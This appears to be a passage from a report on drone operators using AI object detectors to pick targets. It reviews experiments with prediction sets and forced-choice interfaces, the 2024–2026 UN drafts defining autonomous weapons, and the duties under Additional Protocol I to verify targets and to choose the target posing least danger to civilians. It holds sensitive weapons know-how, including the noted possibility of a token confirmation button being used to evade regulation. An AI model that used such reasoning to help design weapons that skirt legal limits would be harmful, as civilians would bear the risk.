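As in the laboratory, boxes probably help drone operators find boxed things faster and make them somewhat less likely to notice an important thing nearby that has no box. The size of the effect doesn't carry over from the laboratory, and it could be larger during the final approach and smaller before it.

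### Highlights compared with boxes alone

Suppose again that the operator alone would notice 60% of the lawful targets, that the detector boxes 70%, and that their misses are independent. If the boxes reduce the operator's chance of noticing an unboxed target by the same proportion as in the 1998 experiment, from 72 to 53, that chance falls from 60% to about 44%. The table separates targets in general from those that the detector never boxes because it has no category for them.

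| Arrangement | Lawful targets in general | Targets with no category, such as the generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cursor alone | 60% | 60% |
| Highlights over a free cursor | 83% | 44% |
| Boxes-only interface | 70% | 0% |

The 83% is the detector's 70% plus 44% of the remaining 30%. It is lower than the 88% in the example when the boxes distracted no one, but well above the other two arrangements. In this example, highlights improve on a plain free cursor as long as the detector boxes more than about 28% of the lawful targets.

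Highlights never do worse than a boxes-only interface on this measure, because the operator can still select everything that boxes alone would allow. In the worst case, an operator in the final seconds looks only at the boxes and never uses the free cursor, so the two interfaces give the same result. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a manufacturer cites a free cursor as proof that the detector doesn't restrict the operator. A test of that claim would have to count how often operators designate unboxed targets at realistic speed.

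Operators do best with a plain free cursor when the detector has no category for the target. A unit looking for generators or antennas might therefore do better with the detector's boxes turned off, or hidden for the first few seconds while the operator searches unaided. The experiments make this plausible, but none of them tested it.

None of these experiments compared highlights with a boxes-only interface either, so the effect of the latter on attention is a guess. It could well make operators miss more than highlights do, because an operator who cannot select an unboxed object has less reason to look for one. Operators still have some reason to look, because noticing a hidden launcher allows them to fly closer in the hope of getting a box, or to report the position to someone with a different drone.

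These experiments also matter for the safety of bystanders. Like the nuclear device, a child beside a boxed truck is unmarked, close to a marked object, and more important than it. A free cursor doesn't protect the child, because the operator doesn't want to select them. The operator protects the child by noticing them and breaking off the attack. Highlights and boxes-only interfaces can both draw attention away from the child, even when the detector boxes every truck correctly.

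## Experiments that limit people to a machine-made list

An interface that highlights detected objects but leaves the cursor free lets the operator select at least as many lawful targets as one that allows only boxed objects to be selected, but it also lets the operator select wrong things outside the boxes. Since 2023 researchers have tested this trade-off on paid volunteers, using pictures of everyday objects instead of targets, and the volunteers did better when their choices were more limited.

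### Strict and lenient lists

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of software that shortens the list of possible answers and makes the person choose from what remains. Most decision aids suggest one answer and leave the person to judge when to trust it. People often misjudge this and can end up less accurate than they would have been alone. With a forced choice, the person no longer has to make that judgement, and the result depends on whether the right answer is on the list and whether the person recognises it. Straitouri and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people, whose mistakes followed a statistical model.

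Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran the experiment with real people a year later, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). They recruited 2,751 people online and collected 194,407 answers, about 70 from each person. Participants had to name the object in a photograph distorted with noise. There were 1,200 photographs and 16 possible labels, such as chair, truck, boat and bear. A classifier, a neural network that names what a picture shows, scored all 16 labels for each photograph, and the labels with high enough scores went on the list.

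In the strict version, participants could pick a label only from the list. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them choose any label the software had left out. These versions closely resemble, respectively, a boxes-only interface and one that highlights objects but leaves the cursor free.

Without a list, people named 76.0% of the objects correctly. The classifier alone got 84.8%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested each version at many settings for how readily a label got onto the list. The strict version was more accurate than the lenient one at all the settings that worked reasonably well. At the most extreme settings the list was often empty. When it was, both versions let people choose from all 16 labels, so accuracy fell back towards what people managed alone.

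This result is the best evidence in favour of a boxes-only interface, because participants in the lenient version did worse even though they had every option the strict group had.

### How conformal prediction builds the list

The software uses conformal prediction to choose which labels to include. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into lists that contain the right answer with a probability the developer chooses. It is a simpler method related to the conformal risk control that Andéol and colleagues applied to detectors.

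The developer starts with $m$ labelled pictures that played no part in training. For each one, the software calculates how badly the classifier did on the true label:

$$s_i = 1 - f_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $f_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's score for the true label $y_i$ of picture $x_i$, so $s_i$ is near 1 when the classifier is confidently wrong. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the $m$ values of $s_i$ from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat{q}$. The list for a new picture $x$ contains every label $y$ for which $1 - f_y(x) \le \hat{q}$.

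Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez held out 120 pictures. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the cut-off is the 115th smallest value, because 121 × 0.95 is 114.95, which rounds up to 115. If that value is 0.88, every label with a score of at least 0.12 goes on the list. A picture scored 0.58 for truck, 0.24 for car and 0.13 for boat therefore gets a list of three labels. A clearer picture, scored 0.97 for truck, gets a list of one.

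The method works because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 120, its value is equally likely to take any of the 121 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 115 is 115 in 121, or just over 95%. A poor classifier makes the lists longer, but they still contain the correct answer 95% of the time.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people easily misread this guarantee. The 95% is an average over many pictures and many possible choices of held-out pictures. It isn't the chance that a particular list contains the truth, although some applied papers describe it that way. Coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the truth, can also differ greatly between kinds of picture. If nine in ten vehicles stand in the open, with 99% coverage, and the rest are under netting, coverage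 for those under netting could be as low as 59% and the average would still be 95%.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for the error rate $\alpha$ at which people were most accurate, rather than settling on 95% coverage. A lower $\alpha$ gives longer lists that seldom omit the right label, but people then have more wrong labels to confuse with it. Except on the easiest pictures, participants were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the list included the right label.

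### Where the gain and the loss come from

A list that sometimes leaves out the right answer can still raise accuracy. In an invented example, people working unaided get 70% of pictures right. A strict list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and when it does, people pick that answer 80% of the time, so their accuracy with the list is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The following table breaks this down for 1,000 pictures, assuming that unaided people do equally well whether or not the list contains the right answer.

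| | Pictures | Right unaided | Right with the strict list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth on the list | 950 | 665 | 760 |
| Truth missing | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 760 |

The list adds 95 right answers by removing tempting wrong labels and loses 35 by removing the right one. No one, however skilled, can label the 50 pictures in the second row correctly, because the right label isn't on the list.

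An "Other" option could recover at most those 35 answers, but people can also choose it when the list contains the correct answer. If that lowers their success on the 950 pictures from 80% to 76%, they get 722 of those right. Even after recovering all 35, their total is 757, three fewer than with the strict list.

Something like this probably happened in the experiment. In the lenient version, there were consistently fewer cases where people found a right answer missing from the list than cases where they answered wrongly although the right answer was on it. This comparison overstates the harm of letting people answer outside the list, because some of those who answered wrongly would also have picked a wrong label from a strict list. The gap between the two accuracy curves doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

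In the invented case, people pick correctly 80% of the time when the list contains the right answer. They do better with the list than without it only if it contains that answer more than 87.5% of the time. At 80% coverage, their accuracy falls to 64%, which is worse than working unaided.

### People who would have been right alone

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when someone who answers correctly alone would have answered wrongly with the system. In the invented case, this harm affects the 35 people in the table who would have been right without the list, a rate of 3.5%.

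This harm is hard to measure directly because a person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without the list. To get around this, Straitouri and her co-authors assume that a shorter list that still contains the correct answer never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. The list then does harm only when it omits the correct answer and the person would have chosen that answer unaided. Researchers can count such cases from unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

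No experiment can verify that assumption for individuals. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that people are on average at least as accurate with the shorter list. Under it, a list could make some people fail while helping at least as many others, so the harm can be estimated only as a range. In the invented case, the range is 3.5% to 32%, because the upper limit adds the 285 pictures that people got wrong alone although the correct answer was on the list. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range is often wide in real data too.

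They applied the method to 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, with lists from five classifiers, and then to the answers from the 2023 experiment. Every setting that restricted people's choice caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a developer had to accept lower accuracy to keep to that limit. The invented list would fail the 1% limit but meet the 5% limit that the researchers also tried.

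Conformal risk control can enforce the same limits using people's unaided answers, but Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge two gaps that matter for weapons. Their definition of harm treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and their method controls average harm, which could hide much higher harm to one group.

### The best list may leave out the likeliest answer

Conformal prediction always adds labels to its list in order of the classifier's score. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) showed that this isn't always the best way to help people. In their example, three possible labels have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first label is correct, people can't recognise it and guess among all three. When one of the other two is correct, people wrongly choose the first label 40% of the time and are otherwise right.

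When people can choose from all three labels, they are right 49% of the time, and no list that follows the classifier's ranking does better. Removing the most likely label raises this to 60%, because people never confuse the other two with each other. The best list is therefore the one without that label, even though people are always wrong in the 40% of cases where it is correct.

The example is contrived, but it shows a risk of optimising for average accuracy. A developer who tuned a drone's category list this way might remove a common type of target because operators kept mistaking other things for it. Average accuracy would improve, but operators could no longer choose that type. De Toni and colleagues also proved that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, though a simple approximate method came close to the best list in their simulations.

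### Lists that people may ignore

A list can help people even when they are free to choose something outside it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with its main comparisons fixed in advance. Including some follow-up tests, the trial collected 42,500 answers from 600 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Those who saw a list could still give an answer that wasn't on it.

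People with conformal lists were more accurate than those without help on all three tasks, and more accurate than those who always saw three labels. They weren't consistently faster. The researchers told participants how often the list would contain the correct label, and participants chose answers from the list at a rate within about a percentage point of that figure.

This weakens the argument that people must be forced to choose from a list because they cannot judge when to trust it. It doesn't refute the 2023 result, because Cresswell and colleagues didn't test a strict list, which might have done even better on the same tasks.

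The model in the trial did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. People who saw its lists tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help, even though they could ignore the lists. An operator would face a similar problem with a rare radar that the detector handles badly, and would probably not know about this weakness.

Most participants in these studies were online volunteers. In the 2024 harm paper, Straitouri and colleagues cite evidence from professionals who used a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses using it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

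Hullman and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right measure in these experiments. A doctor may sensibly treat a suspicious mole as melanoma even when a harmless condition is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than treating a harmless mole. A list of possible labels doesn't rank them or show how credible each one is, so people can reasonably use the same list in different ways. Such lists suit a cautious person who wants to limit the worst outcome, but the 2025 paper notes that caution may not fit the task. Boxes that appear on a drone's screen without scores pose the same difficulty.

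### A wildfire game with tiles that cannot be picked

Labelling a picture is a single decision, but an operator makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what comes next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested forced choice over a series of decisions, using a game about a forest fire.

The game board is a ten-by-ten grid of forest tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the others may spread fire to their neighbours. A burning tile goes out by itself after three steps. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. A neural network trained on the game rates each burning tile by how useful it would be to put out. The software fades the tiles with low ratings, and the player cannot select them.

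A single setting, the margin, controls how much choice the player has. The software rescales the network's scores so that the worst tile gets 0 and the best gets 1, then keeps every tile whose score is within the margin of the best. A margin of 1 lets the player pick any burning tile, while a margin of 0 leaves only the highest-scoring tile, apart from a small random element that occasionally adds another.

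The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games. With the best margin, players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than players who chose freely. The network playing by itself also did much better than people alone, but players with a restricted choice beat it by 2.3%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Players did best with a margin of about 0.1, close to the end of the scale where the machine decides, which let them choose only among tiles that the network rated almost equally good. Most of the improvement came from following the network, and human choice added a little. A commander could use these results to argue for keeping the operator, because the combination did best, or for removing the operator, because the network alone did nearly as well and could be much faster.

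This game looks more like a drone attack than labelling does, since the player picks among objects on a screen and the software puts some out of reach, but its scores mean something different from a detector's. The network estimated how much good it would do to put out each tile, so fading the low-scoring tiles removed bad moves. A detector's score of 0.91 for a tank indicates how closely the object resembles the tanks in its training data, not whether it is the tank most worth hitting, so hiding low-scoring vehicles removes those that are hard to see.

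The researchers also had to play hundreds of games at each setting to find the best margin, and the game gave an exact score every time. Straitouri and colleagues call it a toy game and say that testing on real tasks is still needed, and that high-stakes uses would need extra work on safety and fairness.

### From labels to targets

The labelling task has exactly one right answer, and the strict version made people pick a label even when that answer was missing. A drone operator may have several lawful targets or none, and can also break off the attack. With a boxes-only interface, the 5% of cases in which a strict list guarantees a mistake would therefore become missed chances to attack. That makes the restriction less harmful than in the experiments, provided the operator does decline. An operator under pressure to hit something may instead settle for the best available box.

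The strict list helped because the classifier was better than people at the task they were given. It named 84.8% of the objects correctly, and they named 76.0%. That advantage may not carry over to a drone operator, who has to decide whether an object is a lawful target, which a detector's label doesn't settle. A boxes-only interface would stop the operator from diving at a shadow or a pile of logs, which is a benefit if tired operators do that often. It would not stop a strike on a protected vehicle that has a box, like the ambulance in the invented frame.

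Calling a bear a dog in the experiment harmed no one, but a weapon operator's mistake can. Suppose that, in 1,000 decisions, unaided operators make the right choice 700 times, miss a lawful target 290 times and strike a protected person or object 10 times. With a boxes-only interface, they are right 760 times, miss 210 times and strike something protected 30 times. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 76%, as in the labelling example, while strikes on protected people or objects have tripled. These figures are made up, and such strikes could instead fall. An experiment that reports only accuracy could not show whether they had risen or fallen.

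Detectors usually come without a coverage guarantee, and no public account of Ukrainian attack drones mentions one. Using the detection rate claimed for Avengers, if an onboard detector boxed 70% of the lawful targets, an operator who never made a mistake among the boxes would only match the 70% in the hypothetical unaided case.

A developer could guarantee how often the lists include the true object, but the guarantee would stop holding as battlefield conditions changed. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that adjust the cut-off over time based on how often recent lists have missed the true object. Those methods require someone to find out afterwards what the object was, which may never happen for a launcher that got no box and that no operator noticed. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a generator if the detector had no category for generators. That problem never arose in the 2023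 experiment, because every photograph showed one of the 16 listed kinds of object.

The inventors of the forced list compare it to the automatic systems that stop airline pilots from taking certain actions in normal flight, and Straitouri and colleagues add in a footnote to the 2022 paper that an expert may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A drone could show boxes by default and require the operator to deliberately change modes to get a free cursor. The lenient version let people choose outside the list on every question, so it doesn't show how they would use an option that took some effort and that they rarely needed. The TFL-1's manual tracking mode may already work this way, though the module's makers have not published a comparison between its modes.

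The harm study suggests a test that an army could run before it buys a drone that lets operators select only boxed targets. Operators with a free cursor and no boxes would choose targets in recorded footage, and lawyers and intelligence staff would mark which choices were lawful. The testers would then run the detector on the same frames and measure what share of the lawful choices had no box. That share is the least harm the restriction would do to operators who could have found the target themselves. Testers would need to count launchers and radars separately from trucks, and count how many unlawful choices the missing boxes would have prevented.

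## Target selection in the UN text and the duty to verify

An army that ran such a test would still need to know which rules apply to its drone. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a machine selects the target, and diplomats in Geneva have argued about the wording since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and booby-traps. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked from a rolling text, a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

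### The June 2026 draft

The 5 June 2026 version of the UN text covers weapons whose components "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper by Aurel Sari (2026), traces this wording through successive drafts. In November 2024 it was "identify and/or select, and engage". The Group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, with "and" in place of "and/or".

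Read literally, the 2024 wording covers a drone that finds targets and draws boxes around them by itself, lets a person choose one and then flies itself to impact, because the drone both identifies and engages the target. The 2026 wording would cover the drone only if it also selected the target by itself.

The first sentence of subparagraph 1A in the June draft keeps a system within the definition even if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand. The second sentence excludes a system when the people who plan, order or carry out an attack have themselves determined "the specific target or group of targets" to be hit. The definition therefore covers a drone that a commander sends to hunt for trucks along a road, since the commander has set only a category, but not a drone that an operator points at one truck.

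The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had only a rule that a system remains covered when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The Group added the second sentence, the exclusion, on 5 March 2026. It first applied to personnel who choose the target, but by June the Group had changed "chooses" to "determines". "Determines" is perhaps easier to apply to an operator who approves the only box on the screen, since that person has nothing to choose between.

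### The September report and the November mandate

The Group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new suggestion from the chair on the definition, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report, dated 3 September. By then the definition was paragraph 25 of the report.

One addition under discussion would have made the exclusion depend on the moment of engagement as well as the target. A delegation objected that the essential question was who determines the target, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. The difference could matter when an operator picks a target that the detector has boxed, such as a truck, but leaves the timing of the dive to the drone. Delegations also disagreed about fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch. Another United Nations transcript records a worry that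 excluding them would make the definition too narrow, and support for adding "specific" before "group of targets" to make the exclusion more precise.

According to a third United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out the Group's understanding of the paragraph shortly before the Group adopted the report. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. A "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. It doesn't include a category or class within which the system determines what to attack, and a system that works this way still meets the definition.

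According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the week after the session that the Group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates are probably right, since the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" while delegates finished the text.

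States disagreed about the meaning of the report they had adopted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

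The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. States gave a group of experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group could recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't commit states to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of that year. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations, including 70 CCW parties. That is a majority of the parties, but the CCW works by consensus.

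The definition is therefore still a starting point for further drafting. In the meantime, the existing law of war applies to every drone discussed here, whether or not it meets the definition.

### One click among several boxes

In the invented field, at a threshold of 0.50, an operator whose interface offers only boxes sees six of them. The operator clicks on the military truck that scored 0.84, and the drone flies itself into it. The detector identified the truck, at least in the sense of finding and labelling it, and the drone engaged it, but the operator selected it. The system therefore hasn't identified, selected and engaged the target without a human. Subparagraph 1A leads to the same result, because a person carrying out the attack determined the specific target.

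Sari takes this view in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument published six days before the session. He writes that if a system identifies and engages targets while humans make all the selection decisions, it is attacking preselected targets and 1A already excludes it.

It is less clear that the operator in the field makes all the selection decisions, because the detector had already left out the netted tank, the third truck and the generator. But 1A applies to whoever determined the specific target, regardless of how many other targets that person could have chosen. Under the June wording, some common cases would fall roughly as follows.

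| What the person does | What the person has determined | Inside the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points a free cursor at the generator | A specific target | No |
| Clicks one of six boxes | A specific target | No |
| Approves three boxed trucks and lets the drone pick one | A specific group | Probably not |
| Approves the only box on the screen after a one-second look | Formally, a specific target | Probably not |
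| Sends the drone to attack any truck on a road | A category | Yes |

The fourth row is troubling because it suggests a way around whatever rules eventually apply to autonomous weapons. A manufacturer could keep the software that finds, ranks and attacks targets, and add a button that someone presses each time.

Sari is concerned that when a definition lists identifying, selecting and engaging as separate functions, a nominal human contribution to just one of them could take a weapon outside the definition. Someone could glance at the video, confirm that it shows vehicles, and claim to have taken part in identification. Sari would drop "identify" and define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, with selection understood to include identification, so that a token contribution to identification would no longer be enough to exclude the weapon.

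This repair works for identification but does little about the button press. The person who presses the button contributes to selection itself, which is where 1A draws the line. Sari's working paper notes that some automated tools reduce an operator's decision to confirming a target. The June text does not specify how much a person must know, or how long they must look, before they have "determined" a target. A future instrument could set such a standard, for instance by requiring that the operator can decline a box, can see its surroundings and has a minimum time to look.

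It is unclear how the definition applies to a drone that can attack with or without an operator's approval, as the Hornet reportedly can. If the definition depends on capability, it covers the Hornet even when a unit's policy is that a person decides. But the exclusion in 1A depends on what personnel do in an attack. The Hornet may therefore fall outside the definition on flights where an operator picks the target, or it may always be covered, so that the rules apply on every flight. The chair's statement that the paragraph and its subparagraphs form a single package is compatible with both readings. A drone that cannot attack without an operator's click falls outside the definition on either reading, unless a software update removes that requirement.

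The United States draws the line differently. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in the version of 25 January 2023 that Sari still cited in August 2026, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone with a boxes-only interface fits the second description well. Because that description depends on intent, a Hornet that its makers intend for operator-selected targets could be semi-autonomous under the directive and still be capable, in the sense of the UN text, of working without the operator.

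The definition also leaves some operators without safeguards. The December 2025 draft asked states to reduce bias in data sets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also called for understandable interfaces and testing in realistic simulations. The draft attached these safeguards to lethal autonomous weapons systems, which don't include a drone that waits for a click, though an operator who picks among boxes in five seconds especially needs them.

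### NATO's filters and the detector's

Sari argues that the debate has not settled what target selection consists of. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, which requires a pool of candidates and some criteria. NATO's 2021 doctrine for joint targeting spreads that choice over many steps, each of which removes candidates.

In planned NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first decides which sets of targets may enter the process. Staff locate and describe objects of interest, and those that meet the standard go on a Candidate Target List. Quality control then checks that the intelligence is accurate and current. A validation review checks whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. Staff rank the validated targets against the commander's aims and assess the expected harm to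 civilians before a target reaches the Joint Prioritized Target List. Finally, the crew must positively identify the person or object in front of them as the target on that list.

Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a compressed version of NATO's targeting process, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A drone strike on a truck that appears on a road falls into this category. Ukraine isn't a NATO member and its units have their own procedures, so the comparison shows only where a detector would fit. The detector does much of the finding and fixing, and the tracking software does the tracking. The operator's click is the "target" step.

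On this account, the detector's filtering is part of target selection. Sari uses it to argue that even a fully autonomous weapon doesn't do all the selecting, because people chose the category, built the target profile and set the confidence a match must reach. By the same reasoning, an operator who can click only on the detector's boxes doesn't do all the selecting either. Whether the operator does enough of it for the click to count as target selection is both a legal and a philosophical question.

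A detector filters targets differently from NATO's targeting process. NATO applies political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria and keeps lists along the way, so a planner who wonders why a bridge isn't on the final list can look for it on an earlier one. When a detector discards the third truck with a confidence score of 0.47, its criterion is how closely the truck resembles its training images, and unless the software keeps a log, nobody can find out later that the truck was a candidate.

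Sari also separates weapons from decision-support systems such as the American Project Maven, which marks objects in video for analysts. With decision support, a person always makes at least one decision between the software's output and the use of force. A drone with a boxes-only interface combines the two in one aircraft. Its detector serves as decision support until the operator clicks on a box. The drone is then a weapon in flight, often using the same network to track the target.

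### Who verifies a boxed target

The most important duty for the operator is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Under this rule, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do "everything feasible" to check that its targets are military objectives without special protection. Sari notes that the rule is also part of customary law, so it binds states that are not party to the Protocol. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one judged to be a lawful target.

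He insists on the last part because the duty attaches to a specific person or object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't settle whether the thing a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. He supports this with state practice, such as Norway's military manual, which requires a planned attack to locate "the right person", and the American manual, which requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

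Sari applies the four-part scheme to two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library, and dives on a match. People have already decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, and the weapon does the other three parts. In one mode, the SPICE-250 bomb matches camera images against target types learned beforehand. The parts are divided in the same way, but the machine's share is larger because it uses appearance in place of the legal criteria. The division is different when an operator clicks a box.

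| Part of verification | Software on the drone | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Searches each frame for objects that fit its categories | Looks at the boxes and the rest of the picture, and recalls what intelligence reported |
| Assessing reliability | Discards every detection below the confidence threshold | Judges whether the picture is clear enough to trust the label |
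| Legal characterisation | None, though a label may suggest an answer | Decides whether this object is a military objective |
| Individuation | Keeps hold of the chosen object until impact | Confirms that the object in the box is the one judged lawful |

The software and the operator share the first two rows. Before the operator assesses reliability, the detector has already applied a standard that somebody else set, perhaps months earlier. The operator can be stricter than that standard by declining a box, but would need a free cursor or a way to lower the threshold to be more lenient.

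The operator alone is responsible for the third row, where relying on the detector's label is most dangerous. With the Harpy, people can finish the legal work in advance because an active military radar is almost by definition a military objective. That is nearly true of "tank" on a detector's list but not of "truck", so the operator must still do the legal work when a truck's box appears. An operator who accepts the "truck" label on the ambulance in the invented frame as the answer has skipped the characterisation, and care with the other three parts can't make up for that.

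The operator singles out one object at the click, but the confirmation has to remain true until impact. During a Hornet's dive, only the tracker keeps the drone on the right object. If the tracker loses the chosen truck in smoke and picks up a similar one nearby, the drone hits an object the operator did not verify. Sari's paper describes a related problem in missiles that lock on after launch. If the user widens the search so that the seeker may take any member of a class, the weapon moves from a preselected target towards autonomous selection. Letting a drone reacquire any "truck" within view widens its search in the same way for a few seconds.

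What counts as "everything feasible" depends on the circumstances. International judges have considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object from the information available. An operator who sees a blurred vehicle four seconds from impact can do little to verify it, whereas one whose drone is still circling can fly closer or wait. The duty also covers those who plan attacks. A commander who chooses a drone that shows the detector's box at 150 metres instead of 500 limits what the operator can feasibly do to verify the target.

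Sari proposes that people should hand a task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. He drew this threshold from paragraph 15C of the June text, which required the critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A detector with no published recall for fog or netting would be hard to call predictable or reliable, and one that keeps no record of discarded detections would be hard to call traceable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed the references to all four requirements after Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. According to in den Bosch, the final report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which may restore some of what the Group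 cut.

### When the safer target has no box

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that would bring a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) also requires the attacker to select the one whose attack is likely to put civilians in the least danger.

Suppose two identical army trucks are in the frame, one beside a row of houses and one alone in a field, and attacking either would bring the same advantage. An operator who sees both may attack only the one in the field. But if the detector boxes only the truck beside the houses, the operator might overlook the other.

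An operator with a free cursor who has noticed the safer truck can point at it, so the choice is possible and the rule applies in full. If the interface accepts only boxed targets and that truck has no box, the operator can see it but cannot designate it. If flying closer would bring up a box, or if the radio link is good enough to steer by hand, the choice is arguably still possible and the operator has to try. If neither would work, the operator has only one objective available at that moment, so there are no alternatives to compare under Article 57(3). Other rules still apply, including the rule that an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

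The law judges people on the information they had, so it would be hard to say that an operator who never noticed the second truck broke the rule. Yet a number in the software led to the result that the rule exists to prevent.

How often this would happen depends on the detector. Suppose it has a 70% chance of boxing each truck, independently. It then boxes both trucks 49% of the time, only the safer one 21%, only the more dangerous one 21%, and neither 9%. With a boxes-only interface, the operator could attack only the truck beside the houses in roughly one frame in five. In the earlier example of highlights over a free cursor, where the operator could attack about 83% of lawful targets, this would happen in about 14% of frames (0.83 × 0.17).

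The detector may also be more likely to box the truck that would put civilians in more danger if attacked. A truck hidden in a field is likely to be under netting, while one that has stopped beside houses may be in plain view. If the detector boxes the netted truck 30% of the time and the other 90% of the time, the truck beside the houses is the only one with a box 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7).

Every soldier works with a limited view, and Article 57(3) has never required attackers to search the whole battlefield for alternatives. A gunner doesn't violate it when a hill hides a safer target. A detector's limits are different because people chose the threshold, the category list and an interface without a free cursor. The software detects the third truck but discards it because its score of 0.47 is below the threshold.

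It seems reasonable, then, to apply the rule to planners as well as operators. A commander who knows that the target area includes houses, and who could send a drone with a free cursor or a lower detection threshold, has a choice that the operator lacks. This stretches the rule somewhat, since it is about choosing between objectives and the commander is choosing between tools. Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack, which covers the commander's choice more naturally. Under both duties, an army would need to know how often its detector hides the safer of two targets, which it could measure by testing the detector on recorded footage.

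Article 57(3) covers only objectives that offer a similar military advantage. If the detector misses a rocket launcher in the field and boxes a supply truck beside the houses, the advantages differ, and the article doesn't require the operator to prefer either target. The operator must still weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but may do so without knowing that the launcher exists.

### The Red Cross, Sari and the moment of activation

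In the cases discussed so far, a person chooses the object before the drone commits to it. The sharpest legal disagreement concerns drones that can attack an object no person has chosen, such as a Hornet in hunting mode or an FPV drone that identifies a target after its link has failed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in a 2026 paper. In Sari's account, the ICRC argues that the rules on conducting hostilities presuppose human judgement in a specific context, so humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines. Because an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human involvement once activated, people must make this assessment beforehand. The ICRC treats each strike by the system as an attack that begins at activation, and at that moment the users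 must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period of operation. To make such an assessment realistic, it proposes strict limits on types of target, duration, area and situations of use. It would ban unpredictable systems and those that target people.

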